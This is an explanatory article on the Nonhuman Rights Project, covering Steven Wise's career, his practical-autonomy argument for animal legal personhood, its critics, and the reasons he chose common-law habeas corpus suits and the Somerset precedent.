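# The Nonhuman Rights Project: its founding, Steven Wise's legal theory and its litigation strategy

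## How Steven Wise came to found the Nonhuman Rights Project

The Nonhuman Rights Project is an American nonprofit that asks courts to recognise some animals as legal persons with a right to liberty. The lawyer Steven M. Wise founded it in the 1990s and led it until his death in 2024. Since December 2013 it has gone to court for captive chimpanzees and elephants, and more recently for a group of beagles, but no American judge has ordered any of them freed.

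### Persons, things and cruelty laws

American law classifies whatever comes before a court as a person or a thing. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold at least one legal right, and need not be human. Companies are legal persons, and the Nonhuman Rights Project also lists ships, religious idols and a New Zealand river in *A unique and vital mission*. Animals in the United States are legal things, which can be owned and cannot hold rights.

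In *Legal Personhood and the Nonhuman Rights Project*, Wise (2010) described a "high, thick legal wall" between humans and all other animals. He wrote that courts tell a human who claims a right that she may possibly have it, then consider the arguments, but answer "Impossible" to an animal's claim because the judge has needed to know only the animal's species. Wise therefore first wanted a state's highest court to declare only that one animal has the capacity to hold a right. Courts could then argue about which rights it ought to have.

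Corporate personhood gives only limited support to the case for animal personhood. Richard Epstein, a law professor at New York University, told Bostonia, Boston University's magazine, that a corporation has human members and that giving it rights is an inexpensive way to protect theirs. No corporation has only animals as shareholders. Epstein's objection doesn't refute the definition, since the law can clearly make a person of something that is not a human being. But it does mean that Wise needed a separate reason to make a chimpanzee a legal person, and he spent years looking for one that judges would accept.

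Wise looked in the common law, which judges make by deciding cases, rather than in statutes or constitutions. A judge interpreting the word "person" in a statute has to ask what the legislature meant, and no legislature had chimpanzees in mind. In the common law, judges themselves classed animals as things, so judges can revise that classification. The Project argues that they have a duty to do so because the common law is supposed to keep up with changes in morality, science and human experience.

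The common law also supplied a procedure, habeas corpus, a court order that makes whoever detains someone justify the detention before a judge. Another party may ask for it on the captive's behalf, and if the detainer has no good justification, the judge orders the captive's release. New York, where the Project brought its first suits, also offers an order to show cause, as Wise (2017) explained in *Introduction to Animal Law Book*. This order makes the detainer appear and argue without bringing the detained individual to court, which is useful when that individual is a chimpanzee. Both procedures protect persons, so a judge would have to treat an animal as a person to free it this way.

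Statutes against cruelty already forbid some ways of treating animals, but Wise argued that a ban on harming something does not give that thing a right, so he did not simply ask for stricter statutes. He used to point out that laws against stealing cars give no rights to cars, according to Nautilus' *Attorney for the Animals, Your Honor* (2024). Because cruelty is a crime, the authorities decide whether to act on it, and neither the animal nor a human acting for it can ordinarily sue to make the cruelty stop.

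Christopher Berry, a later executive director of the Nonhuman Rights Project, gives a recent example in *NhRP Executive Director's Reflections on Animal Rights Awareness Week*. In 2025 a Wisconsin judge found probable cause that Ridglan Farms, which kept beagles, had committed animal cruelty, and appointed a special prosecutor. Berry writes that this process could at most punish past wrongdoing and could not protect the dogs still on the premises.

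Not every court has shared Wise's view that animals have no legal rights. In 2004 a federal appeals court said that animals "have many legal rights" under federal and state law, but held that the whales and dolphins in the case could not sue under the statutes they relied on. Wise thought the court had confused its categories, because an entity that is not a legal person cannot hold any rights. The disagreement is partly about what "right" means. Animals have many rights if the word covers any protection the law gives for their benefit, but the dolphins had none that helped them if it covers only what a court will enforce on an animal's own behalf.

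### From *Animal Liberation* to the rejected chapter

Wise studied chemistry at the College of William & Mary, where he joined the movement against the Vietnam War. He earned a law degree from Boston University in 1976 and began his career as a criminal defence lawyer. In 1980 a friend handed him *Animal Liberation*, the 1975 book in which the philosopher Peter Singer argued from animals' ability to suffer that humans owe them far better treatment. "I closed it a changed man," Wise wrote. He became a vegetarian and started taking animal cases, including the defence of dogs that faced being put down as dangerous or a nuisance. For a year he thought he was the only lawyer in the world doing this.

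At a conference in New York in November 1981, Wise learned that two San Francisco lawyers, Joyce Tischler and Lawrence Kessenick, had formed a national organisation called Attorneys for Animal Rights. It soon became the Animal Legal Defense Fund, and Wise was its president from 1985 to 1995. The Fund brought lawsuits, as did Wise and others through their private practices, but the suits followed no common plan and Wise found the results "unsatisfactory". There was also hardly any legal scholarship to build on, because the people then writing in defence of animal rights were moral philosophers.

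In 1987 Wise and David Favre, a law professor and colleague at the Fund, began to plan a longer-term effort. They first thought the main obstacle was standing, the requirement that whoever sues has a sufficient stake in the dispute, but later came to think it was the animals' lack of personhood. They expected the work to take a very long time because views would have to change in law schools and among the public, as well as among judges.

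The two men drafted an article arguing that chimpanzees should have common law rights to bodily liberty and bodily integrity, meaning rights not to be confined or physically interfered with. They chose chimpanzees because they believed that chimpanzee cognition was of the same kind as human cognition and that scientists knew more about it than about the cognition of any other nonhuman animal. They chose those two rights because the interests behind them are basic to both humans and chimpanzees and need much the same protection. Thirty years later, Wise wrote that the Project had kept to these decisions.

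Nobody published the article. A law review rejected it, and so did Singer and the philosopher Paola Cavalieri, who had asked for it as a chapter in *The Great Ape Project*, a book they were editing. According to Wise, they rejected it at the last moment, mainly because they found it too legal, too practical and at odds with the book's philosophy. He and Favre were "outraged". Wise gave this account some 25 years later, and the editors may have remembered it differently.

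Singer's book had brought Wise to the cause of animals, but Singer's rejection of his chapter helped push him away from philosophy as a way of winning cases for them, and this shaped all his later work. "Out went moral philosophy," Wise wrote, though he immediately added that a proper jurisprudence of animal rights would still use moral philosophy where it was relevant, in a form suited to legal argument. A judge need not agree with Singer or any other philosopher, so Wise decided that the most fruitful arguments would appeal to values that judges had absorbed as students and lawyers and then endorsed in their own written decisions.

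Favre soon left for an interim deanship, and Wise carried on alone. He spent seven years in the Boston University libraries reading legal history from Mesopotamia onwards, to learn who had held rights, who had not, and how those without rights had gained them. He decided to build his argument on the values of liberty and equality. He later used liberty to derive practical autonomy, his test for which animals qualify for basic rights.

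### Teaching and books

Wise's theory had almost no readers in the 1980s. When he offered in 1985 to teach animal law at all six Boston law schools, none replied. Vermont Law School invited him to teach in 1990, and Harvard did so a decade later. Christopher Green, then the head of Harvard's animal law programme, told Bostonia that only nine law schools had offered such a class when Wise came to Harvard, compared with more than 160 by 2017. Wise was not responsible for all of that growth, but his influence on Green was more direct. Green had left Harvard Law School to train as a vet, and re-enrolled when he learned that Wise would be teaching there.

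Wise spent the 1990s setting out his ideas in law reviews. His long 1998 article *Hardly a Revolution* anticipated most of the important arguments that the Project later made in court. By then he had concluded that few people read law reviews, and that year he decided to put the material into plain language for a commercial publisher. The resulting book, *Rattling the Cage* (2000), argued for the legal personhood of chimpanzees and bonobos. The judge Richard Posner reviewed it in the *Yale Law Journal*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in the *Harvard Law Review* and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in the *New York Times*.

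*Drawing the Line* (2002) extended the argument to all the great apes, elephants, whales, dolphins and some other species. Wise's third book grew out of a plaque to Granville Sharp that he came across by chance in Westminster Abbey while touring London radio stations. Sharp was an abolitionist involved in the case of James Somerset, an enslaved man who won his freedom through habeas corpus in 1772. Wise had given the case about a page in *Rattling the Cage*, and he now devoted a whole book to it, *Though the Heavens May Fall* (2005), which he intended as a blueprint for how any legal thing might go to court to become a person. He later published a history of slavery and exploitation along North Carolina's Cape Fear River (2009) and, with two co-authors, a graphic novel about one of the Project's elephant cases (2023).

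### When the organisation began

Accounts date the founding to 1995, 1996 or 2007, largely because the organisation has had two names. Wise wrote that he incorporated the Center for the Expansion of Fundamental Rights, a body for litigation and education, in 1996. The Animal Law Conference's *Kevin Schneider*, a biography of a former director of the Project, also gives 1996. The organisation's own biography of Wise, *A renowned animal rights pioneer*, and its anniversary page, *Our story*, give 1995, the year his presidency of the Animal Legal Defense Fund ended. Both dates could be right if Wise launched the organisation in 1995 and incorporated it in 1996.

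The Nonhuman Rights Project itself began in 2007 as a project of the Center. Bostonia gives 2007 as the founding date and Florida as the place. In 2010 Wise still described himself as president of the Center and director of "its Nonhuman Rights Project", and the Center took the Project's name only in 2012. The legal entity therefore dates from the mid-1990s, and the organised preparation for lawsuits from 2007. The choice of date affects how patient the campaign looks, since the first suit, in December 2013, came about eighteen years after the Center was founded and six years after the Project began.

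In 2010 the Project was mostly a research effort, and volunteers did much of the work. Wise counted about fifty researchers in seven working groups. Half of them belonged to the Legal Working Group, which had set out to research some two dozen substantive and procedural questions in the law of all fifty states, to find the courts most likely to be receptive. A Scientific Working Group was later to locate the apes, elephants, whales and dolphins held in the most promising states. Natalie Prosin became the first executive director in 2011. The paid staff grew slowly, reaching six full-time and three part-time workers by 2017, when the budget was $900,000.

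### The Project since Wise's death

Wise was diagnosed with cancer in 2021 (Cusack, 2023). He died in February 2024, aged 73, of complications from glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Peggy Cusack had been acting executive director since 2023. Prosin had held the post from 2011 to 2015 and Schneider from 2015 to 2022. In July 2024 the Nonhuman Rights Project (2024) announced the appointment of Berry as executive director. He had spent thirteen years managing litigation at the Animal Legal Defense Fund, Wise's former organisation.

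Berry has since become chief strategy officer, and Jessica Almy is now executive director. Holt (2026), in *The NhRP's Statement on the Passing of Kimba the Elephant*, attributed the organisation's statement that October to Almy. She litigated wildlife cases early in her career. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Jessica Almy*, she later ran policy for the Good Food Institute and obtained over $50 million of public money in that job.

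The organisation she leads is still small. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Financial Statements for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) show income of $2.75 million, including $561,025 worth of donated legal work, or about $2.2 million without it. Spending was $2.65 million, about half of it on litigation and a third on education and public relations. The Project ended the year with net assets of $4.16 million, enough to cover roughly a year and a half of spending at that rate.

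The Nonhuman Rights Project has widened its aims. Its *Search for Executive Director* (2026) sets out three lines of litigation. The first is Wise's original campaign for the bodily liberty of great apes, elephants, whales and dolphins. The second concerns standing and representation, the procedural rules that decide whether a court will hear an animal's claim. The third, a departure from Wise's earlier approach, seeks to derive enforceable rights from existing cruelty laws. Outside its liberty cases, the Project will act for animals of any species.

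## Practical autonomy: the ground Wise gave for animal rights

The Project's original campaign depends on a claim about animals' minds. Wise built his case on two values, liberty and equality, and each gave him a separate argument. Someone has a liberty right because of a quality she has, regardless of what others are like, and an equality right because she resembles, in a legally relevant way, someone who already has that right.

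### The argument from liberty

The liberty argument has four steps:

1. Judges protect people's liberty because they value autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life.
2. The autonomy they expect of a human being is modest.
3. Some animals have that much autonomy.
4. Those animals therefore qualify for basic liberties, starting with bodily liberty and bodily integrity.

Wise began his argument with New York court rulings that let a competent adult refuse life-saving treatment. He read them as equating a loss of autonomy with a loss of dignity, and he considered dignity a source of fundamental rights. In *Hardly a Revolution*, Wise (1998) preferred the term "dignity-rights" to "human rights" because it refers to the qualities behind the rights and not merely to the holder's species.

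The second step matters because philosophers often mean something demanding by autonomy. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, an autonomous agent can step back from her desires and judge them by a principle. Wise rejected this standard because it would leave out many humans whose liberty judges protect every day. He proposed a "realistic" autonomy instead, which he later called practical autonomy. By the ordinary standard, as Wise explained in *An Argument for the Basic Legal Rights of Farmed Animals* (2008), a human is autonomous if she has preferences and can act to satisfy them, or can make choices, even ones she cannot evaluate well. A being has practical autonomy if she:

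- can desire something;
- can act intentionally to try to get it; and
- has enough of a sense of self to understand, "even dimly", that it is she who wants it and is trying to get it.

This presupposes consciousness and sentience, but not necessarily self-consciousness. The sense of self may involve very little, as in an example that Wise borrowed from a scientist and that Posner (2000) repeats in his review of *Rattling the Cage*. When a lion chases two gazelles, each must realise that she is one of those being chased, and that things will go badly for her if the lion catches her rather than the other.

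According to *Contemporary Debates on the Status of Animals* (2005), the philosopher Tom Regan had already credited mammals with roughly this kind of autonomy, meaning that they have preferences and can act on them. Wise added the claim that judges already use such a standard for humans.

The third step depends on evidence, which is strong for chimpanzees. They deceive, pretend, imitate, understand symbols and solve problems that require them to represent things in their minds. Posner, who rejected Wise's conclusion, agreed that the book "convincingly shows" formidable mental abilities in chimpanzees.

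Wise said practical autonomy was sufficient for basic rights, but never said it was necessary. If it were necessary, newborn babies and people with severe brain damage would lose their rights, which no judge would accept. Every animal that lacked practical autonomy would also be excluded, and Wise wanted to allow for rights on other grounds.

The argument's weak point is the move to the fourth step, because the autonomy rulings Wise relied on all concern human beings. A judge can accept them all and still say that she values only human autonomy. Wise thought she would then have to explain why species matters, and he used the argument from equality to demand that explanation.

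### Scoring the evidence

Nobody can directly observe a desire or a sense of self in another animal, so in *Drawing the Line* Wise scored the strength of the evidence for them. Famous Trials' *Comparing Species* explains that he took the idea from the zoologist Donald Griffin, who suggested using a number from 0.0 to 1.0 to express how certain we are that an animal feels, wants, acts intentionally or knows it has a self. Wise called this number an autonomy value. Humans score 1.0, and other species score higher the more their behaviour resembles ours and the closer they are to us in evolution. Any species that recognises itself in a mirror gets at least 0.90.

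Animals that score above .70 should be legal persons with at least some rights, according to Salon's review, *“Drawing the Line” by Steven M. Wise* (2002). The scale sorts five animals as follows:

| Animal | Autonomy value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | .98 | Passes easily |
| African grey parrot | Above .70, just ahead of the elephant | Passes |
| African elephant | Above .70, the lowest of those that pass | Passes |
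| Dog | .68 | Narrowly fails |
| Honeybee | .59 | Fails |

Chimpanzees are closely related to humans and succeed on nearly every kind of test. Parrots are only distantly related to us, so their score depends on behaviour. Alex, a research parrot, had a vocabulary of about a hundred words, seemed to grasp colour and shape as abstract ideas, and kept track of a hidden nut when someone moved it from one container to another. Elephants, which the Project later represented in court, only just pass. In 2008 Wise wrote that we know the great apes and at least some whales and dolphins have practical autonomy, but that African elephants and grey parrots "probably do, too—or at least come close".

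Dogs do well on a test that might seem difficult. When a person playing fetch turns away, a dog will carry the ball round to her front, as if it understood that she has to see the ball before she can throw it. Honeybees surprised even Wise. Their score owes much to the waggle dance, which they use to tell one another where to find food, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Don't slander your parrot* describes. Wise also tested his four-year-old son, who passed by a smaller margin than one might expect.

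The numbers on Griffin's scale measure confidence, not amounts of autonomy, and Wise mostly used them that way. Salon instead describes a continuum from "stimulus-response machines" to full autonomy, which would make a dog about two-thirds autonomous. But dogs missed the cut-off partly because scientists had done few formal studies of their intelligence, which is a reason to be less sure about dogs, not evidence that they are less autonomous. Similarly, one successful mirror experiment would lift a species to .90 without changing anything about the animals.

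Wise also suggested that a being that falls short of practical autonomy might receive some liberties in proportion to how close it comes. He argued that courts already do something similar for humans. For example, an adult with a severe mental disability may have no right to move about in the wider world but may still move freely within her home or an institution. Applying this proposal to animals would require a measure of how much autonomy an animal has, which a confidence score doesn't provide.

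The cut-off is harder to defend than the scores. Wise borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which doubt about a serious harm is a reason to guard against it. He called it "the most terrible injustice we can inflict" to treat a being with practical autonomy as a thing.

Suppose a score is the probability that a being has autonomy. At a score of .70, withholding rights has a 70% chance of being wrong, and granting them has a 30% chance. The expected harms of the two choices are equal at that score only if wrongly granting rights is about 2.3 times as bad as wrongly withholding them. A cut-off of .70 therefore implies that ratio, but Wise believed nearly the reverse. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would be .50, and the dog and the honeybee would both pass.

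Wise may not have meant his scores as strict probabilities, and he probably chose the cut-off for tactical reasons. He admitted that asking for too many rights for too many animals at once was bad strategy, and The Wilson Quarterly quotes his aim as a "realizable minimum" of rights. But the precautionary principle would not give a judge a reason to draw the line at .70. Salon's reviewer also expected opposing expert witnesses to attack the science behind the scores, which would leave judges free to keep the old rule that people are persons and animals are things.

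### Beth and the argument from equality

Wise's second argument, which does not depend on the scale, starts from the case of a child called Beth, which reached the highest court in Massachusetts in 1992. When Beth was a month old, the straps of her car seat caught round her neck in a road accident and cut off the oxygen to her brain. At ten months she was in an irreversible coma. She could not see, hear or move with any purpose, and her doctor testified that she would never regain consciousness.

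Her court-appointed guardian argued that she could suffer no indignity from her medical care because she had no cognitive ability. The court replied that people do not need cognitive ability to enjoy basic liberties, and that incompetent people have the same claim to respect, dignity and freedom of choice as anyone else.

Wise thought the judges valued autonomy so highly that they used a legal fiction, attributing it to a child who plainly had none. He turned the case into a classroom exercise in which students had to imagine a human body that could breathe and digest but had no mental life, then add whatever qualities would rationally justify making it a legal person. The qualities had to be provable in court, which ruled out a soul. Wise said he had often seen it asserted that being human is enough for legal personhood, but had never seen an argument for it.

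If Beth has a right to bodily integrity, the judge has to explain why a chimpanzee does not. The judge cannot cite the chimpanzee's lack of reason or language, because Beth lacks them too. She could deny that Beth has rights, but hardly any judge would. Otherwise she has to say that being human makes the difference, and explain why.

Critics have tried to explain why Beth has rights and a chimpanzee does not. Richard Cupp, a law professor who filed a brief against the Project, argued that infants and people with severe impairments are other humans' children, siblings and parents, so denying them rights would harm a community we all belong to. Famous Trials' *The Case AGAINST Recognizing Animals as "Persons" for Legal Purposes* sets out this argument, along with Epstein's point that the law gives disabled people extra protection because they are human. Cupp's argument is more than a bare assertion,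 so Wise overstated his case. But it supports rights for Beth without showing why a chimpanzee should be denied them. If family ties are enough for rights, some other quality may be too.

The argument from equality has a different problem, which is that it seems to prove too much. Beth had no mental life, so any conscious animal has more of one than she did, including the dog that scored .68 and probably a hen. In 1998 Wise limited the comparison to animals with full or substantial autonomy. That limit makes the argument easier for judges to accept, but Beth's case doesn't require it.

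By 2008 Wise was extending the argument to farmed animals, to the degree that they have complex minds. He could not say how complex their minds were, and he complained that the industries that profit from these animals had never bothered to find out. He quoted an admission in a textbook on pig production that little was known about pigs' behavioural needs.

### Why Wise asked only for immunities

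Wise classified rights using a scheme that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld devised early in the twentieth century. Hohfeld noticed that lawyers used "right" for several different relations between two parties, and he paired each with its effect on the other party.

| Kind of right | What the holder has | Effect on the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Freedom to do something | Has no right to stop her |
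| Claim | A right that someone perform a duty | Owes her that duty |
| Power | The ability to change legal relations, for instance by suing | Is liable to have his legal position changed |
| Immunity | Protection from having something done to her | Has no legal ability to do it |

The ban on slavery creates an immunity, since nobody has the legal ability to turn a person into property. A contract creates claims, such as a builder's claim to payment. Some theorists hold that a being can have a claim or a power only if it can understand it and choose to assert it. Wise noted that many scholars disagree, but his argument didn't depend on who was right, because the holder of an immunity doesn't have to understand it or choose to assert it. Someone else can enforce it for her in court through habeas corpus. Wise therefore asked only for bodily liberty and bodily integrity, which he classed as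 immunities.

The classification is open to challenge because a right not to be locked up can also be seen as a claim, since it corresponds to everyone else's duty not to lock the holder up. This mattered when courts began to ask whether a chimpanzee could bear duties in return for rights.

In 1998 Wise argued not only for immunities but also that, in some states, criminal laws meant to protect animals had already given them claim-rights. That argument fits badly with his remark that laws against stealing cars give cars no rights, unless the difference is that lawmakers wrote the cruelty laws for the animals' sake. The Project's first lawsuits did not rely on this argument, but its newer attempt to derive enforceable rights from cruelty laws closely resembles it.

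### Should minds decide rights?

Posner accepted much of Wise's science but doubted that it settled anything about rights. He wrote that some rights, such as voting, depend on mental capacity, but that most people would find it offensive to give a monkey greater rights than a profoundly disabled human because the monkey was cleverer. He thought it just as odd to protect dolphins and parrots more than horses because of their intelligence, which invited the joke "They don't have syntax, so we can eat them." He also asked what Wise would do about computers, which might one day have as many "neurons" as a chimpanzee and be conscious.

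Wise defended his book in a law review article, *Rattling the Cage Defended* (2002), and later answered Posner, Epstein and Cupp on Famous Trials. He wrote that the Project "never argues that autonomy and self-determination are required" for personhood, only that anyone who has them is entitled to bodily liberty. This answers the objection about disabled humans, who lose nothing if a monkey also gains a right. It is a weaker answer to the objection about horses, because a test that includes dolphins but excludes horses until there is more research still grants protection according to intelligence.

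Posner also objected that Wise asked judges to take a first step without telling them what would follow. He asked whether a right to life would oblige humans to protect animals from predators, whether animals would need their own habitats, and who would take priority when human and animal rights conflicted. Wise called such questions straw men. He replied that animals would have rights only against humans, and that nobody denies children all rights because they cannot vote or make contracts. He added that judges are there to decide hard cases, guided by liberty and equality. His reply works for voting and predators, but it is less reassuring about how many species would gain rights after the chimpanzee, because the argument from equality has no obvious limit.

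Posner and Cupp also feared that animal rights would harm vulnerable humans. "If chimpanzees equal human infants, human infants equal chimpanzees," Posner wrote, and Cupp predicted that society would slowly lose respect for the least intelligent people. Wise replied that no such thing had ever happened, and that men did not lose the vote when women gained it. Neither side had direct evidence, since no American court had yet granted an animal the rights Wise sought.

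Nussbaum objected from the opposite direction, because she wanted the law to do more for animals. Her review of *Rattling the Cage* ended with a call for "good theories" to correct our self-serving judgments about them, and she did not think Wise had supplied one. In *Working with and for Animals*, Nussbaum (2017) called his theory the "So Like Us" approach, a label she still used when McCordick interviewed her for *Martha Nussbaum's Case for Animal Rights*. In her view, it keeps the old ladder of nature with humans at the top and only adds a few species beside us. Wise's tests favor abilities that humans happen to be good at, though birds are better than us at remembering distant places and dogs hear sounds we can't. She considered the sign language of captive apes a "pet trick", since apes do not use it when they live without humans. She wrote that his theory offers nothing for pigs and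 chickens.

That last charge is too harsh. In his essay on farmed animals, Wise offered the precautionary principle, proportional liberties and the argument from equality as possible grounds for their rights, though he could not say without better research that any of these animals qualified. He was also open about his tactics, describing the first cases as "kicking the first door open". Nussbaum replied that a theory based on likeness to humans would exclude other animals once apes had won rights. Her capabilities approach starts from each species' own way of life. It seems to describe animals better, but it is harder for a judge to apply, because she would have to adopt a new theory of justice before she could free a chimpanzee.

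She also found his idea of autonomy unclear, because he compared chimpanzees to five-year-old children, and nobody thinks that five-year-olds should run their own lives. She was discussing *Rattling the Cage* and a 2016 documentary about the Project, and the three conditions in Wise's other writings answer only part of her complaint. A five-year-old may want very much to leave home but is not legally allowed to. Wise's chimpanzees would not have gone free either, since he asked courts to move them to a better place where they would still be supervised.

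The legal scholar Gary Francione would not rank animals by their mental abilities. He starts from a principle that most people already profess, that it is wrong to make animals suffer unnecessarily. He concludes that we should not eat them, hunt them or kill them for clothing, as The New Republic's *Slaughterhouse Jive* reports. If the capacity to suffer is enough, it makes no difference whether a hen recognises herself in a mirror, and requiring her to do so repeats the mistake of valuing animals by their resemblance to us.

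Wise agreed in principle that the capacity to suffer could be a basis for rights. He argued from autonomy instead because the capacity to suffer "appears irrelevant to common-law judges" when they decide who has basic rights, so his disagreement with Francione was largely about what would win in court. If judges also rejected the autonomy argument, there would be much less reason to prefer it.

### The definition used in court

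In its New York chimpanzee cases, the Project relied on expert witnesses to define autonomy. New York judges had praised autonomy for decades without clearly defining it. Professor James King, one of nine experts on chimpanzee cognition who gave the Project sworn statements, defined it as "behavior that reflects a choice" and does not come from reflexes, innate behaviour or conventional learning such as conditioning. He wrote that an autonomous individual directs its behaviour through an internal cognitive process that nobody can observe.

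King's definition is stricter than the three conditions in that it excludes behaviour with a simpler explanation. A honeybee's dance would not count if it is innate, however much information it carries. The definition is looser in that it does not mention a sense of self, which Wise's test requires. The other experts filled that gap with evidence that chimpanzees have self-consciousness, memories of particular events and an ability to plan.

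King's definition also has no scale, so an opposing lawyer could dispute whether chimpanzees make choices, but could not challenge a score such as .98 or call a cut-off arbitrary. Wise claimed only that a chimpanzee had enough autonomy to decide whether it wished to be detained, which is the central question in a habeas corpus case. He did not claim that it could weigh up medical treatment, as the patients in the New York cases could.

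## Choosing the legal action, the state and the first animals

Wise still needed a lawsuit in which a judge would have to consider his theory. He and his researchers had to decide what to ask for, which body of law and which procedure to rely on, where to sue and on whose behalf.

### Personhood before standing

Wise came to see standing, the obstacle he and Favre had first meant to attack, as the last of four. In 2010 Wise described the pyramid he drew for his students, which has four levels. From the bottom up, they are:

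1. **Legal personhood:** can this individual hold any right at all?
2. **Rights:** which rights does she have, and do they include the power to sue or to have someone sue for her?
3. **Private right of action:** does any law allow a lawsuit over this particular wrong?
4. **Standing:** has she suffered an injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy?

An animal must pass each level to reach the next. Wise thought standing would rarely be a problem, because a chimpanzee in a tiny cage has plainly suffered an injury, her owner has caused it and a court could end it. Humans can also fail at the third level. The federal Animal Welfare Act doesn't allow private suits, whereas the Endangered Species Act allows "any person" to sue.

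That phrase mattered in *Cetacean Community v. Bush*, the 2004 case about whales and dolphins. The judges found that the animals were not persons under the Endangered Species Act and concluded that they had no standing. In Wise's terms, the animals had failed at the first level, but the judges went on to the fourth. Wise saw the same confusion in the case of Kama, a dolphin for whom he sued the New England Aquarium in 1991. The judge noted that the Marine Mammal Protection Act authorises suits only by persons, but ruled that Kama lacked standing.

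The animals would have lost on either analysis, but the difference affects what a lawyer does next. If standing is the obstacle, she can look for a statute with more generous wording, whereas if it is personhood, she needs somebody with authority to declare that an animal can hold rights. Congress could do that by rewriting a statute, but Wise chose to ask judges. That meant asking for the largest change first, and the risk was that a judge who was willing to hear an animal's complaint, but not to reclassify the animal, would have no smaller step to take.

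### A right in the common law

Wise distrusted statutes because lawmakers who wrote "person" had not been thinking of animals. In *The Entitlement of Chimpanzees to the Common Law Writs of Habeas Corpus*, Wise (2007) used rulings on human fetuses to show how much could depend on that word. In 1984 the highest court in Massachusetts gave "person" its ordinary meaning in a vehicular homicide statute, treating it as a synonym for "human being". North Carolina courts held that a fetus was a person under the state's wrongful death statute but not under its homicide statute.

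The common law had changed more freely. In 1884 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, ruled that a fetus was only a part of its mother and could not be a common law person. Nearly every state adopted his rule, and all of them abandoned it in the twentieth century. New York's highest court did so in 1951, when its judges said they had a duty to re-examine a rule if justice demanded it. Wise took this as a model because judges had made a rule about who counted as a person and had corrected it when science proved them wrong. However, the change only allowed claims for injuries suffered before birth, and it did not require anyone to give up property.

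Wise also knew that many judges would not use this freedom. He distinguished among judges who treat past decisions as fixed rules, judges who treat them as broad principles, and judges who would rather get the law right than leave it settled. A judge of the first kind would almost certainly refuse to make a chimpanzee a legal person.

*Litigating Animal Captivity* (2022) emphasises another danger, which is that legislatures can override the common law. Statutes and regulations already govern how people may keep animals, so a judge might accept that chimpanzees once had a common law right to liberty and still conclude that legislation had displaced it. The chapter suggests arguing instead that a particular animal's captivity is unlawful because its keeper is breaking a welfare statute. That argument seems easier to win, but it would not help an animal whose keeper obeys the law. The Project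 rejected this approach in its liberty cases.

### Why habeas corpus

A common law right also needs a procedure for enforcing it. Wise favoured habeas corpus partly because the common law writ (a court's written order) covers private captors, and most of the Project's likely opponents were private owners. England's later Habeas Corpus Act of 1679 dealt with people held on criminal charges, and American federal courts do not normally use habeas corpus against private individuals.

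The procedure is also quick. A judge can decide without the usual pretrial exchange of evidence or oral testimony, and without applying many of the rules of evidence. This suited a case that would rest on written statements by scientists.

Finally, captives often cannot reach a court, so the law lets someone else file the petition without showing any personal harm from the detention. Judges have usually turned away strangers, however, and federal courts require a "next friend" to be truly dedicated to the captive's interests. Some federal courts also require a significant relationship with the captive. Wise found state courts less strict about this, which was another reason to avoid the federal ones.

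One earlier attempt abroad was encouraging. In 2005 prosecutors, law professors and others in Bahia, Brazil, petitioned for habeas corpus on behalf of Suica, a chimpanzee in a zoo. The judge said he could have dismissed the petition at once but accepted it because the question deserved debate. Suica died before the judge ruled.

The main difficulty was that habeas corpus normally sets a prisoner free, and nobody could safely release a chimpanzee into an American town. If the Project won, it would have to ask the judge to move the animal to a sanctuary, where it would still be confined. Lynch (2023), in *Writs of Habeas Corpus for Nonhuman Primates in the United States*, reports that the Project recognised this problem and pointed to children and people with mental illness, whom courts sometimes transfer to other custody instead of releasing. Six Project researchers studied more than a dozen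 aspects of the writ, including this one.

### *Somerset v. Stewart* and its critics

Wise (2015) wrote that the Project modelled its first lawsuits partly on *Somerset v. Stewart*. Kidnappers took James Somerset from West Africa as a child, and Charles Steuart, a Scottish merchant, bought him in Virginia and later brought him to London. Somerset escaped in 1771, but slave-catchers found him and chained him aboard the *Ann and Mary*, a ship bound for Jamaica, where Steuart intended to have him sold. Somerset's godparents asked Lord Mansfield, the chief justice of the Court of King's Bench, for a writ of habeas corpus.

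Mansfield issued the writ, though he could easily have refused. He could have treated the godparents as strangers with no right to petition, or held that the writ protected persons and that Somerset was property. The ship's captain answered by describing Somerset four times as Steuart's slave and property, and some judges believed that a court had to accept a captor's account of the facts. Mansfield nevertheless ordered Somerset's release on 22 June 1772. He called slavery so "odious" that only positive law, meaning expressly enacted law, could support it, and England had no such law.

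*Somerset* offered Wise a way around a problem in his plan. If only a person can use habeas corpus, an animal that the law classes as a thing cannot use it to have a court decide whether it should be a person. Mansfield had issued the writ before deciding Somerset's legal status, and Wise wanted an American judge to do the same for a chimpanzee. He also regarded the ruling as American law, because nearly every state had adopted the English common law, and so he could cite it as the state's own precedent.

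Wise wrote that Mansfield had implicitly abolished slavery in England, and the subtitle of *Though the Heavens May Fall* calls the case the trial that "led to the end of human slavery". *Litigating Animal Captivity* disputes that history. Many people now read the ruling as making slavery unlawful under English common law, but Mansfield freed only one man, and no rush of petitions followed. A statute authorising slavery would have changed the result. American slavery rested on such statutes, and it ended only after a civil war. The historian Paul Halliday, whom the chapter quotes, wrote that a judge could not use habeas corpus to outlaw a whole system of bondage that colonial legislatures had created.

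Wise's own research supports part of this criticism. He recorded that Northern courts regularly let Black people challenge their enslavement through habeas corpus, while Southern courts refused because they held that slaves had no liberty for the writ to protect. Statutes on captive animals give an American judge a reason for refusal that Mansfield did not have.

Mansfield may also have taken a smaller step than Wise suggested. He had already granted habeas corpus for enslaved men whom the navy had seized, though he did so at their masters' request and returned the men to them. Wise thought this a misuse of the writ, but it suggests that Mansfield, unlike a judge hearing a chimpanzee's case, did not have to extend habeas corpus to a new kind of being to hear Somerset's. *Somerset* is therefore better authority for hearing a petition from someone whose status is in dispute than for changing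 that status.

Other critics object to comparing animals with enslaved people at all. The same chapter cites Angela Harris, who observed that such analogies often assume that the African American struggle for rights is over and has succeeded. Claire Jean Kim argued that these analogies draw attention away from what was specific about slavery and from the position of Black people today.

Besides citing a precedent, Wise wrote that humans "enslave" chimpanzees and told Bostonia that "we're the masters, they're the slaves". He reasoned that anyone deprived of bodily liberty and forced to serve others is a slave. That definition leaves out much of what concerned Harris and Kim, including race and its continuing effects. The Project could have avoided calling chimpanzees slaves and still used *Somerset* to explain when a judge may issue a writ, without weakening its legal argument.

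### An older writ in reserve

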